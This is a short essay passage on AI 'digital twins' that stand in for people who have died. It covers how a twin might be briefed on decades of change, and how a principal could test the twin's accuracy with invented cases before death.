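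A briefing also can't reproduce the forty years of friendships, losses and arguments that the engineer would have had by surviving until 2026. But the engineer died in 1985, and it isn't clear that opinions formed by living through those years would be more truly the engineer's than opinions formed by hearing about them in an afternoon. The engineer could have settled this while alive by leaving instructions for the briefing, such as "Tell me what has changed, in several different orders, and do nothing unless I keep giving the same answer." Hardly any of those words are likely to become obsolete.

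None of this would be much use with the digital twins that researchers have built so far. A twin could give the same answer 120 times and still be a poor model of its principal. Before dying, the principal can test the twin's accuracy by deciding fifty invented cases, including some about countries and occupations that no longer exist, and comparing those decisions with the twin's. After the death, the trustee can still question the twin but can no longer check its answers with the principal.
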